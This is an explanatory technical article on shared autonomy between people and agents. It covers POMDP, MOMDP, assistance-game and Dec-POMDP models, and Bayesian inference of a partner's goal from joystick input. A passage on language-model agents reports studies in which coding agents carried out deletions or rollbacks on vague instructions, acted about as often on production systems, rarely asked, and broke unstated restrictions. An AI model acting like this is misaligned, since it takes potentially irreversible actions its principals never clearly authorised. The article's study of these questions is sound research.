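# Shared Autonomy and Mixed Observability: When an Agent Should Act on or Question a Partner's Choices

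## How a person and an agent share a task when each knows different things

In shared autonomy, a person and an automated agent both influence the course of one task. The agent may be a robot arm that someone with limited use of their hands steers by joystick, a car that sometimes returns control to its driver, or a language model that edits files on a person's behalf. The term comes from robotics. Schilling, Kopp and colleagues write in *Towards A Multidimensional Perspective on Shared Autonomy* that its older sense covers the range between teleoperation, where the person commands every movement, and full autonomy. This range includes shared control (person and machine act at the same time), traded control (they take turns) and supervisory control (the machine works and the person monitors it). Schilling and colleagues argued for a wider sense that includes cooperation generally, with roles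 that both sides negotiate and can change as they work. The wider sense suits delegated work on a computer better, because the person doesn't steer the agent from moment to moment.

An agent and its human partner seldom have the same information or abilities. Zilberstein (2015) pointed out in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* that a person may see or infer more about the situation than the agent does. The person may also be able to do things the agent cannot, such as climbing stairs, or do some things better, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. The agent can also have the advantage, for example when it has measured something the person has only glanced at.

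### Two bottles on a table

*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which a person and a robot each know something the other doesn't. The person is using a joystick to clear a table with a robot arm. There are two bottles on the table, and the person pushes the joystick left. This is decent evidence that they want the left bottle, but the robot can't be sure, because people overshoot and correct themselves, and an arm moving straight ahead could be heading for either bottle. The robot also knows that the left bottle is too heavy for the arm, which the person does not.

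In this setup the joystick only sends a signal, and the software decides where the arm goes. Nikolaidis and colleagues contrast this with a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. If those two push in opposite directions with equal force, the table doesn't move, so a robot that plans for speed has a reason to give way to a stubborn partner. A joystick user can't block the arm this way, so software that maximised only task performance would always go to the right-hand bottle and ignore the person.

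The robot has four broad responses. It can follow the partner's choice, in this case by moving the arm left and failing to lift the bottle. It can act on its own estimate while the joystick signal is still ambiguous, heading for the bottle the person probably wants. It can ask, which takes a few seconds and some of the person's patience. Or it can object by telling the person that the left bottle is too heavy and, in the extreme case, override them and go right.

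An agent that acts on an estimate fills in a choice its partner has left open, while an agent that overrides replaces a choice its partner has already made clear. The two can look alike from outside, since either can send the arm somewhere the person did not want. If the estimate is wrong, the agent needs to get better at inferring what the person wants. More evidence about the person's wishes won't settle whether an override was right, because the person and the agent disagree about the bottle.

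Objecting is much milder than overriding, because the person still decides. An override is easiest to defend when it prevents a dead end, which Zilberstein describes as a state from which the task can no longer succeed even with human help, such as a Mars rover with a flat battery and no way to charge it. A system that must avoid dead ends needs some way to block human actions that lead to them. A heavy bottle is usually not that serious, and refusing the person can damage their trust in the robot. People who lose trust in a robot may stop using it, so Nikolaidis and colleagues later tested, with 51 participants, a robot that insists only when the person seems willing to switch.

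### Hidden states and beliefs

To choose among these responses by calculation, a designer first has to write down what the agent does not know. A hidden state is a fact that matters to the decision but that the agent cannot observe directly. At the table it is the person's goal:

g ∈ {left, right}

The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible values of the hidden state:

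b(g) = P(g | everything observed so far)

Bayes' rule gives the new belief after an observation o:

P(g | o) = P(o | g) × P(g) / P(o)

P(g) is the belief before the observation, P(o | g) is how likely the observation would be if g were the true goal, and P(o) is the overall probability of the observation, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose the robot starts at even odds, people who want the left bottle push left 80% of the time, and people who want the right bottle push left 30% of the time because they overshoot. After one push to the left, the probability that the person wants the left bottle is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or about 0.73. A second push to the left raises it to about 0.88.

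The 0.88 depends almost entirely on the invented figures of 80% and 30%. In a real system, those figures would come from a partner model, which is the agent's set of assumptions about how a person's goals, beliefs and abilities produce their actions. If the real person is clumsier than the modeled one, 0.88 is too high. The calculation also leaves out the bottle's weight. The robot can become 99% sure that the person wants the left bottle without learning whether they would still want it if they knew its weight.

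A robot that takes many small steps also needs a model of how the steps add up. The usual one is the Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the current state is fully visible and, together with the agent's action, determines the chances of what comes next:

MDP = (S, A, T, R)

In an MDP, S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, with the highest expected total reward. Designers often give later rewards somewhat less weight than immediate ones. In shared autonomy, T can depend on both parties' actions. With the joystick, only the robot moves the arm, so T doesn't depend on the partner's action, which the robot instead uses as evidence about the goal.

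That evidence needs the partially observable version, the POMDP, in which the agent does not see the state directly and acts on a belief about it:

POMDP = (S, A, T, R, Z, O)

Z is the set of possible observations, and O(o | s′, a) is the chance of observing o after action a has led to state s′. A policy now assigns actions to beliefs. At each step the agent works out how the hidden state may have changed and then applies Bayes' rule to what it has just observed:

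b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), summing over s

The part about change matters at the table because people switch goals, and seeing where the arm is going can make them switch.

In a POMDP, asking a question can be the best action available, even though it does nothing for the task directly, if the answer improves later choices. POMDPs of realistic size are usually too hard to solve exactly, so it helps to use a mixed-observability model, which separates what the agent can see, such as the arm's position, from what it has to infer.

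### What partners owe each other

A robot that plans with a POMDP will mention the weight of the bottle only if doing so raises the expected reward. Philosophers and early AI researchers approached the problem differently, trying to work out what it takes for two parties to do something together.

The philosopher Michael Bratman builds shared intention out of ordinary individual plans. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) gives the example of two people travelling to Boston. Each intends that they go together, partly by way of the other's intention and through compatible sub-plans. Each will keep this intention as long as the other does, and all of this is largely in the open between them. If one traveller learns that the other needs help with the luggage, they are under rational pressure to help, because the trip they intend includes the other's part in it.

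The requirement that sub-plans fit also excludes some kinds of coercion and deception, notes Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, which applies Bratman's framework to software and robots. A robot that quietly drifted to the right-hand bottle while its partner pushed left would fail that requirement, even if the table ended up clear. (Bratman claims only that the conditions are sufficient for acting together, so this does not prove that the two were not cooperating in some looser sense.)

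*Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) turned ideas of this sort into a specification for designing agents. Parties to a collaborative plan need mutual belief in a recipe for the task, though the recipe may be incomplete. They must intend that the group's action happen and that their collaborators succeed at their own parts, and they must have plans for those parts. For example, if Kate and Dan are making dinner, Kate might make the appetizer, Dan the lasagna, and both of them the dessert. Neither has to know the recipe for the other's dish, but they have to avoid needing the same pan at the same time, and to talk if either sees a clash coming.

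*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) comes closest to describing a duty to object. In its example, driver A is leading driver B home and realises that he does not know where B lives. If each driver had only an individual intention, A could speed off and leave a puzzled B behind. The paper therefore defines a joint commitment that neither driver can simply abandon. It proves that a member who privately concludes that the goal is impossible, and will not change their mind, gives up the goal but becomes committed to making its impossibility mutually believed. Mutual belief means that each member believes it, each believes that the other does, and so on.

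In the bottle example, the theorem requires the robot to say that it cannot lift the left bottle if the two are jointly committed to picking up that bottle. If they are committed only to picking up a bottle, the goal is still achievable, so the theorem does not require the robot to say so.

The theory also assumes that partners can always reach mutual belief, and it doesn't account for the effort this takes. Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) have since shown that joint behavior can occur without full common belief, which is hard to achieve in practice, and that weaker forms can be enough. A partner still has to decide whether a remark is worth the interruption.

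### Acting, asking or doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) assigns values to the possible results of an agent acting, asking or doing nothing. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software may take the next step. The paper's test case was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked with Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut used the text to estimate the probability that they wanted to see their calendar or schedule something. It then did nothing, asked, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct. Several of the paper's twelve principles concern this uncertainty. One recommends that an unsure agent do less, but do it correctly. For example, if LookOut could not determine the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week.

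The choice rests on expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service:

EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

EU(nothing) = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

Setting the two equal gives the probability above which the agent should act. If B is what the user gains when the agent provides a wanted service instead of doing nothing, and L is what they lose when it provides an unwanted one, the threshold is L / (L + B). When L is four times B, the agent should be more than 80% sure the service is wanted before it acts. The threshold rises when the user is deep in other work, because interruptions then do more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry and would lose more from the agent's inaction.

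Asking adds a third line to the comparison. A question about a service nobody wants is usually less annoying than the service itself, while a question about a wanted service is a bit worse than just getting it. Some invented utilities, on a scale from zero to one, show the effect:

| | Service wanted | Service unwanted |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

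With these values the agent should do nothing when p is below about 0.29, ask between 0.29 and 0.86, and act above 0.86. If questions are more of a nuisance, so that the utility of asking is, say, 0.3 lower in both columns, then either acting or doing nothing beats asking at every probability. LookOut let its users set the utilities, or set the two thresholds directly.

These calculations treat only what the user wants as uncertain. That is reasonable for a calendar, where a user who wants to schedule a meeting is generally not mistaken in wanting to. But Horvitz's scheme doesn't account for a person at the table who wants the left bottle and would not if they knew its weight. The same method can handle this case if the agent has a second hidden state for what its partner knows.

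### The same choice for language-model agents

Telling a coding agent to delete "the old one" in a project with several old branches leaves the target unclear, much as a vague push on a joystick does. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested instructions like this on 69 kinds of software maintenance task, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back releases. They wrote each task in 32 versions, keeping the system and the correct action fixed while varying how clearly the instruction stated the intended action, how precisely it identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran with confirmation prompts switched off.

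When the instruction named the target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, that fell to 8.6%. Agents acted less often as references got vaguer, but they still acted in about 60% of runs, down from about 71%.

By Horvitz's reasoning, an agent should also act less often when a mistake would do more harm. But when Ji and colleagues moved the same operation from a contained setting to a shared or production system, agents acted almost as often (64.0% of runs, down from 65.5%). Agents asked in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the model and its harness, the software that connects it to its tools. The models included small ones (Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini), so stronger models may well do better.

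*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, on 48 tasks with different pieces of information made ambiguous or removed. The success rate was 76.5% with full instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing goal. Some of that drop occurred because questions got no reply, so an agent that rightly stopped to ask was counted as not finishing the task. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers would have raised success on the missing-goal tasks to 36.6%.

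Answering the agents' questions would have helped much less when the missing information was a restriction. With a restriction left out of the instructions, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks and broke the restriction in every one they finished. Counting these as failures is harsh, since nobody had told the agents about the restriction. The roles are reversed from the heavy bottle example, because here the person knows of the hazard and the agent does not. The agents rarely asked in these cases, and replies to the questions they did ask would have raised success from zero to an estimated 3.2%.

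## Choosing a model of who can observe what

A bottle that is too heavy and a restriction nobody mentioned are both easy to leave out of a model, because the party who knows about them may not realise that the other doesn't. A designer can guard against this by listing every fact that could change the agent's best action, and then marking whether the agent, the partner, both or neither can see it. For the two bottles, the list might look like this:

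| Fact | Agent | Partner | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the arm is and how it last moved | Sees it | Sees it | Visible state |
| Which bottle the partner wants | Must infer it | Knows it | Hidden state |
| How readily the partner would switch bottles | Must infer it | Knows it only roughly | Hidden state |
| That the left bottle is too heavy | Knows it | Doesn't know it | Reward |
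| What the partner believes about the weight | Must infer it | Knows it | Hidden state, if the robot can explain |
| Which bottle the robot is heading for | Knows it | Must infer it from the movement | The robot's estimate of what the partner infers |
| Whether the right bottle has a loose cap | Doesn't know it | Doesn't know it | Hidden state, if it could change the choice |

Nikolaidis and colleagues gave their robot a model with no hidden state for what the partner believes about the bottles. In the model, the bottles differ only in their reward, which is 11 for reaching the better one and 10 for the other. That is reasonable for a robot that can only move. A robot that could also speak would need the hidden state, because in a model without it, explaining the weight takes time and changes nothing.

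Facts that neither party can see are the easiest to miss. For example, when a person asks a coding agent to delete an old branch, neither of them may know that a colleague has unfinished work there. It helps to note beside each such fact how it could be discovered, in this case by checking the branch's recent history.

### A belief over the hidden part only

Once the list exists, the mixed-observability MDP, or MOMDP, is a natural first model to try. The visible part of its state is x and the hidden part is y. Ong, Png and colleagues (2010), in *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, define it by nine components:

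MOMDP = (X, Y, A, Z, T_X, T_Y, O, R, γ)

X and Y are the sets of possible values of x and y. A, Z, O and R mean the same as in a POMDP, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The transition function has two parts, one for how the visible state changes and one for how the hidden state changes along with it:

T_X = P(x′ | x, y, a)

T_Y = P(y′ | x, y, a, x′)

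Since the agent knows x, it needs a belief only about y. After taking action a, seeing the new x′ and receiving observation o, it updates that belief as follows:

b′(y′) ∝ O(o | x′, y′, a) × Σ T_X(x, y, a, x′) T_Y(x, y, a, x′, y′) b(y), summing over y

T_Y affects how confident the robot is about the partner's goal. After two pushes to the left in the earlier example, the robot was about 88% sure that the partner wanted the left bottle. If the robot now moves right, and a partner who sees this switches to the right bottle with probability 0.25, the probability of "left" drops to 0.88 × 0.75 = 0.66 before the next push. A third push to the left raises it to about 0.84. It would have reached 0.95 if the robot had assumed that goals never change.

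In the model of Nikolaidis and colleagues, the observable part of the state, x, combines the arm's position with its last move and has 52 possible values. The hidden part combines two goals with five levels of adaptability, which is the probability (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) that the partner switches to the goal the robot appears to be pursuing. That makes 52 × 2 × 5 = 520 states but only 10 hidden combinations. A plain POMDP would maintain a belief over all 520 states, although the robot can rule out 510 of them from its arm's position and last move.

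The more of the state an agent can observe, the more computation this saves. Ong and colleagues describe an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 orientations, or 12,500 states. With a good pressure sensor and gyroscope, the vehicle can measure its depth and orientation, so its belief covers only the 100 positions. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) uses the same split for an agent that can ask an adviser for suggestions. The agent can't observe the adviser's reliability, but it can observe how many questions it has left, so tracking that number adds relatively little computation to planning.

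Sometimes the agent cannot observe any part of the state exactly. If a sensor's error is small compared with the other uncertainties, the designer can treat it as zero and accept a less accurate model. Ong and colleagues also give a method that loses no accuracy, in which x is the sensor's reading and y is the difference between the reading and the true value. They prove that every policy has the same expected reward in the resulting MOMDP as in the original POMDP. The method saves computation only when each reading leaves few possible true values.

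### Two meanings of mixed observability

In the technical sense, "mixed observability" describes what one agent can see, so even a robot alone on the sea floor can have it. People also use the phrase more loosely for two parties who each see something the other doesn't. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), for example, a person and a robot look at the same target construction from different sides. The robot uses a language model to predict what the person would do under each candidate goal, then compares the predictions with what the person does.

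A MOMDP can represent some of what the looser sense covers, but only from the agent's side. If the designer adds a yes-or-no variable for whether the partner knows the left bottle is heavy, the two-bottle model grows to 20 hidden combinations and 1,040 states, which is still small. The designer then has to specify how the partner behaves in each case, such as how often someone who has heard about the weight still pushes left. The model doesn't include the partner's reasoning about the robot unless the designer builds it into those probabilities.

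### When the partner is planning too

The simplest alternative is a plain POMDP with a hidden goal. Like a MOMDP, it treats the partner as a source of evidence whose behavior follows fixed probabilities. The only difference is that it doesn't separate the visible part of the state from the hidden part. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a cooking task to show when this model is good enough. A person and a robot each prepare one unit of an ingredient at a time, or nothing. The person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes), and the robot doesn't know which. If the person chooses actions based only on their recipe and what is already prepared, the robot can treat the person as part of the environment. Many joystick users probably behave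 much like this, and the model allows fast approximations such as hindsight optimization, which plans as if the goal were about to become known.

It fits less well when the person thinks about what the robot will conclude. Both recipes need bread and meat, so someone who wants soup and wants the robot to know it should start with a tomato. How much this helps depends on how the robot will respond, so no fixed table of probabilities describes the person's behavior.

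An assistance game covers this case. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a game between a person and a robot who receive the same reward:

Assistance game = (S, A₁, A₂, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ)

S is the set of world states, which both parties see. A₁ is the set of the partner's actions, and A₂ is the set of the agent's. T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) is the probability of moving to state s′ from state s when they take actions a₁ and a₂. Θ is the set of possible goals or preferences. Only the partner knows the true one, θ, which stays fixed. R(s, a₁, a₂; θ) is the reward they share, and P₀ is the probability distribution over the starting state and θ. A solution gives a policy for each party. The partner has an incentive to teach and the agent has an incentive to learn, without the designer having to reward teaching or learning separately.

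This makes assistance games attractive when a person will work with the agent for long enough to adapt to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a person who acts as if the robot weren't there is not, in general, acting optimally. But the optimal pair of policies assumes perfect coordination beforehand, which a new user hasn't had, and the tomato works as a signal only if the robot interprets it as one.

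The standard assistance game also assumes that the agent has no private information, which is false in the heavy-bottle case. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which each party receives its own observations. It adds two sets of observations, Z₁ and Z₂, and a function O(o₁, o₂ | s′, a₁, a₂) that gives the probability of each pair. The partner still knows θ, but may not know the state of the world. In principle, this version fits the two bottles best. One odd consequence, which the paper proves, is that even an assistant that fully shares the partner's goal sometimes has to choose an action that shows the partner less, because the choice itself conveys more important information.

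A partially observable assistance game is a special kind of decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define this more general model for any number of agents. With two, it is:

Dec-POMDP = (S, A₁, A₂, T, R, Z₁, Z₂, O)

Each party follows a local policy that maps its own history of observations to actions, and the planner looks for the pair of local policies with the highest expected shared reward. Bernstein and colleagues had in mind teams such as two robots pushing a box, which have to stop pushing to communicate. The model suits teams in which both members keep learning things privately, communicating takes substantial time or effort, and someone can give each member a policy in advance. It could describe a trained crew following a procedure, but it is a poor description of somebody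 who has just picked up a joystick.

Nested-belief models don't need an agreed joint plan. In an interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011) introduce in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, the state includes a model of the other party:

Interactive state = (state of the world, model of the partner)

The agent's model of its partner can include the partner's beliefs, even those about the agent. A level-0 agent considers only the world. A level-1 agent considers what the partner wants and will do, and a level-2 agent also considers what the partner thinks the agent will do. At the table, a level-2 robot could represent a partner who keeps pushing left because they think the robot hasn't understood them. Unlike the other models with two planners, an interactive POMDP also works when the two parties want different things.

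The weakness of the nested model is the computation needed to solve it, which recent work avoids in different ways. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) uses the model only to track what a human teacher thinks a software learner has understood. A separate rule picks the learner's feedback, so the method never solves the model for an optimal policy. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) replaces explicit nested beliefs with training in stages. It first trains simulated partners to adapt to a set of fixed robot policies, then freezes those partners and trains the robot to work with them.

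*A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) proposes leaving beliefs out of the model. It extends the state of an ordinary MDP with an "interaction context" that records who holds the initiative, how the other party may respond, and whether the task is going normally or needs recovery. The policy can then account for how a choice now affects the person's attention later. If the person is becoming less engaged, for example, the agent might wait, ask for confirmation or carry on alone. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a snowy bridge, and a human must steer it even if the robot's own estimate favors another choice.

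The main advantage is that standard MDP methods can solve the model. The extended abstract by Shekhar and colleagues leaves proofs and experiments to a longer version, so it's hard to say how well the idea works. An ordinary MDP has no hidden state, so the designer has to measure engagement from observable behavior, perhaps by how fast the person replies. Someone who replies slowly might be distracted or might doubt the robot, and the model would represent both cases with the same state. Shekhar and colleagues do say that a designer could add a model of beliefs.

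### What the complexity results mean in practice

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them exactly grows with their size, in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues build on earlier proofs for the single-agent models and add their own for the decentralized one. The results below are for planning over a limited number of steps, fewer than the number of states:

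| Model | Complexity | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete | Polynomial time is enough |
| POMDP or MOMDP | PSPACE-complete | Probably no polynomial-time method; known exact methods can take exponential time |
| Dec-POMDP with two or more agents | NEXP-complete | Certainly no polynomial-time method; probably doubly exponential time |

The MOMDP shares a row with the POMDP because, as *FHHOP* (2012) points out, a designer can rewrite either as the other. Separating the visible part saves a lot of work in many problems, but it can't help when nothing is visible. Emmons and colleagues note that the third row's difficulty also applies to partially observable assistance games.

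Counting policies illustrates what "doubly exponential" means. Suppose each party has three actions and receives one of two observations after each step. Over five steps, a local policy must specify an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 possible histories, so each party has 3³¹, or about 600 trillion, policies. Over ten steps, there are 1,023 histories and about 10⁴⁸⁸ policies. A single agent has the same number of policies, but it can use its belief in place of the whole history. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) explains that no such summary is generally available in a Dec-POMDP, because what one party should do depends on what the other has privately seen.

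The problem is easier in some special cases. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that it is only NP-complete when the parties' observations together reveal the full state and neither party's actions affect the other's part of the world or what the other observes. Shared autonomy hardly ever meets the last condition, because the person watches what the robot does.

The original assistance game is easier for a different reason. The partner's only private information is θ, which they learn at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a designer can therefore turn the game into a POMDP for one planner, with |S| × |Θ| states. But the planner can have many choices at each step, because it picks both an action for the robot and a rule that gives the partner's action under every possible goal. This makes |A₁|^|Θ| × |A₂| choices. In the cooking task each party has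 four actions, so two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 choices, and ten recipes would give more than four million.

Malik and colleagues found a way around this. While planning, the algorithm already has the robot's response to each action the partner might take, so it can calculate the value of each of those actions and predict which one the partner will choose. It then has to search only over the robot's four actions. The prediction can allow for mistakes by the partner, as long as the chance of each action depends on its value. But the calculation requires the partner to know the full state. A partner who doesn't know that the bottle is heavy will misjudge the value of pushing left, so the method fails in cases where the agent has something to tell them.

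Nested models require more computation with each level. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi show that if beliefs can nest without limit, an agent can in general only approximate the optimal plan. *NestRL* stops at level 2. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) reduces the computation to polynomial time by assuming that the other party plans as if the world were fully visible. This assumption is most accurate when that party has good sensors and good control.

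These results are for exact solutions in the worst case, and a robot arm rarely needs an exact solution or a worst-case guarantee. Ong and colleagues computed a good approximate policy for a planetary rover problem with almost 295,000 states in 24 seconds, on a PC with 2 gigabytes of memory, helped by the fact that only 2,048 combinations were hidden. A designer with a few dozen hidden combinations can usually expect to solve a MOMDP, but one who needs a full Dec-POMDP will probably have to simplify it.

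### How solvers find a policy

Most POMDP solvers rely on the fact that the value of a fixed plan is a weighted average. Suppose that heading left is worth 10 if the partner wants the left bottle and 4 if they want the right, while heading right is worth 6 and 11. (These figures are invented.) If b is the probability that the partner wants the left bottle, the two plans are worth:

V(left) = 10b + 4(1 − b)

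V(right) = 6b + 11(1 − b)

The lines cross at b = 7/11, so the robot should head left when it is more than about 64% sure. Each plan's list of values, such as (10, 4), is called an α-vector. A policy is a collection of α-vectors, and the agent follows the plan whose α-vector gives the highest value at its current belief.

Exact solvers struggle because the number of possible plans grows very quickly as the agent looks further ahead. Point-based methods find good plans for only a sample of beliefs. SARSOP, which Nikolaidis and colleagues used for the two bottles, starts from the initial belief and grows a tree of beliefs the agent could reach. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable reward. At each belief it explores the action with the highest upper bound, which steers the search toward beliefs a good policy would visit. It then works back up the tree, tightening the bounds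 with the values found further down. Along the way it discards actions and α-vectors that can't be part of the best policy.

The MOMDP makes the working-back step faster. For the two bottles, each α-vector has 10 entries instead of 520, so building one takes about 1/52 of the work. The solver can also discard more α-vectors, because it keeps only those that are useful for the current visible state. Updating the belief gets no faster, since a good implementation already skips the 510 zeros. Ong and colleagues compared the two approaches on a game in which a robot chases a target it usually can't see. With 29 positions on the map, SARSOP reached the same reward in 4.7 seconds using the MOMDP and 16.5 seconds using the plain POMDP. With 55 positions, the times were 19 and 736 seconds. The plain POMDP can be faster when many visible states call for similar plans, because each α-vector it builds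 applies to all of them.

SARSOP does this work in advance, so the robot can respond almost instantly to the joystick. It needs the full tables of probabilities, though, and nobody can write those down for a coding agent that might run any command. POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) needs only a simulator. It represents the belief as a large set of guesses about the hidden state. Before each action it draws a guess, simulates what would follow, records the total reward, and repeats this thousands of times, building a tree of possible futures. At each point h in the tree, it tries the action with the highest score:

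score(h, a) = average reward so far + c × √(ln N(h) / N(h, a))

N(h) counts the visits to h, and N(h, a) counts how often the search tried action a there. The second term favors actions the search has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly. After each real action, the agent keeps the guesses that fit what it observes. POMCP can handle far larger problems than a solver that stores every probability, but the agent has to pause to search before each action, and the simulator still needs a realistic model of the partner. POMCP can also miss a rare hazard that few or none of the guesses contain.

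### Signs of the wrong model

An agent that treats its partner as part of the environment may do well until the partner reacts to it. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate this with a game where an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors while another agent may also be opening them. If the first agent models the other's actions as random noise, what it has heard goes out of date faster, and it never learns the other's habits.

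A simple test is to swap a partner who has fixed habits for one who adapts. Biswas and colleagues did this in a cooking game where two players must agree on one of three recipes without talking. Agents trained with five earlier methods succeeded about 95% of the time with fixed partners, but 35% to 56% of the time with adaptive ones. Often each player waited for the other to commit. When the researchers retrained the same five designs with adaptive partners, success rose to 68–92%, so the main problem was the partners the agents had trained with. With 25 human players, the *NestRL* agent completed 79.6% of its games, compared with 52.0% for the strongest earlier method.

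A model can also assume too much coordination. Biswas and colleagues trained pairs of agents together, as one might when solving a Dec-POMDP. The agents succeeded every time with their training partners but 18.75% of the time with agents from other pairs, because each pair had developed private signals that other agents didn't understand. An agent that works well with its training partner but badly with new users probably has the same problem.

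A missing hidden state is harder to spot, because Bayes' rule divides all of the probability among the listed possibilities. Suppose the partner wants a cup standing between the two bottles, and so pushes left and right alternately. With the earlier figures of 80% and 30% for pushes to the left, twenty such pushes leave the robot about 94% sure that the partner wants the right bottle. Yet even that goal explains the pushes poorly, since someone who wanted the right bottle would push left ten or more times out of twenty only about 5% of the time. A designer can check for this by logging how probable each observation was under the model, and can add a "something else" goal to absorb such cases.

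A model can also be too elaborate. If removing a hidden variable never changes what the agent does, the variable only adds complexity. In the two-bottle model, the hidden part is worth tracking only because there is a penalty for disagreeing with the partner.

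## Inferring the partner's goal from their actions

Once the model includes the partner's goal as a hidden state, the agent can estimate it using Bayes' rule. The designer lists the candidate goals and gives each one a prior probability, and the agent updates these probabilities after every action the partner takes.

In the two-bottle example, where a left push had a likelihood of 0.8 under one goal and 0.3 under the other, two such pushes raised the belief in "left" to 0.88. Suppose the partner then pushes forward, and that people do this 10% of the time whichever bottle they want. The new belief is 0.1 × 0.88 / (0.1 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12), which is still 0.88, because the update depends only on the ratio between the likelihoods. The belief would also stay at 0.88 if forward pushes were extremely and equally rare under both goals, even though such a push would suggest that the partner wants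 something else entirely.

### Where the likelihoods come from

With two bottles and three kinds of push, a designer could measure the likelihoods by watching people. An arm that moves continuously among many objects has too many combinations of position and command for that, so designers usually calculate the likelihoods from a partner model. The most common one is noisy-rational choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value:

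P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′, g)), summing over all actions a′

Q(s, a, g) is the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally toward goal g. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably people pick the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action.

Suppose that pushing left, forward and right are worth 2, 1 and 0 to someone who wants the left bottle, and 0, 1 and 2 to someone who wants the right one. (These values are invented.) The formula then gives:

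| β | Someone who wants "left" pushes left | Pushes forward | Pushes right | Belief in "left" after one left push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 42% | 33% | 25% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.2% | 0.998 |

The same push can make the robot almost certain of its partner's goal or barely change its estimate, depending on the value the designer chose for β. If β is too high, the robot treats an accidental push as deliberate.

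Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply the formula to a whole movement ξ, using its cost C under each goal g in place of the value of single actions:

P(ξ | g, β) = exp(−β C(ξ, g)) / ∫ exp(−β C(ξ′, g)) dξ′

With β fixed, this is the model of behavior used in maximum-entropy inverse optimal control. Inverse optimal control (also called inverse reinforcement learning) infers the costs that would explain a set of demonstrations. Many patterns of behavior fit the same demonstrations, so the maximum-entropy version picks the one that matches them on chosen features, such as path length, and is otherwise as random as possible. This choice leads to the exponential form. A robot can therefore learn a cost from demonstrations and later use the same formula to recognize the goal.

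The integral covers every movement the arm could make, so Zurek and colleagues approximate it. Their approximation depends mostly on the excess cost, which is the cost so far plus the lowest possible cost of finishing, minus the lowest possible cost of the whole movement. For example, if the cost is distance traveled, both bottles may start 45 cm from the hand. After traveling 30 cm, the hand is 20 cm from the left bottle and 35 cm from the right. The excess is 30 + 20 − 45 = 5 cm for the left bottle and 20 cm for the right. With β = 0.1 per centimeter, and leaving out a smaller correction, the belief in "left" is e^−0.5 / (e^−0.5 + e^−2), or about 0.82.

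### Combining several cues

A robot can observe more than the joystick. Jain (2019), in *Mathematical Models for Human-Robot Systems in Assistive Robotics*, describes a recursive filter, developed with Brenna Argall, that takes in any number of non-verbal cues:

b_t(g) ∝ P(o₁ | g) × … × P(o_k | g) × Σ P(g | g′) b_{t−1}(g′), summing over g′

Each o is one cue, and the sum allows for the person having changed goals since the last update. Jain tested a version with two cues: the distance from the robot's hand to each goal, and how well the person's command agreed with the direction an autonomous robot would take toward that goal. The second cue was scored with the noisy-rational formula, using a β fitted to each person during a training task. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the cues are independent once the goal is known. This assumption is doubtful here because commanding the hand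 toward a bottle also brings it closer, so the filter probably counts some evidence twice.

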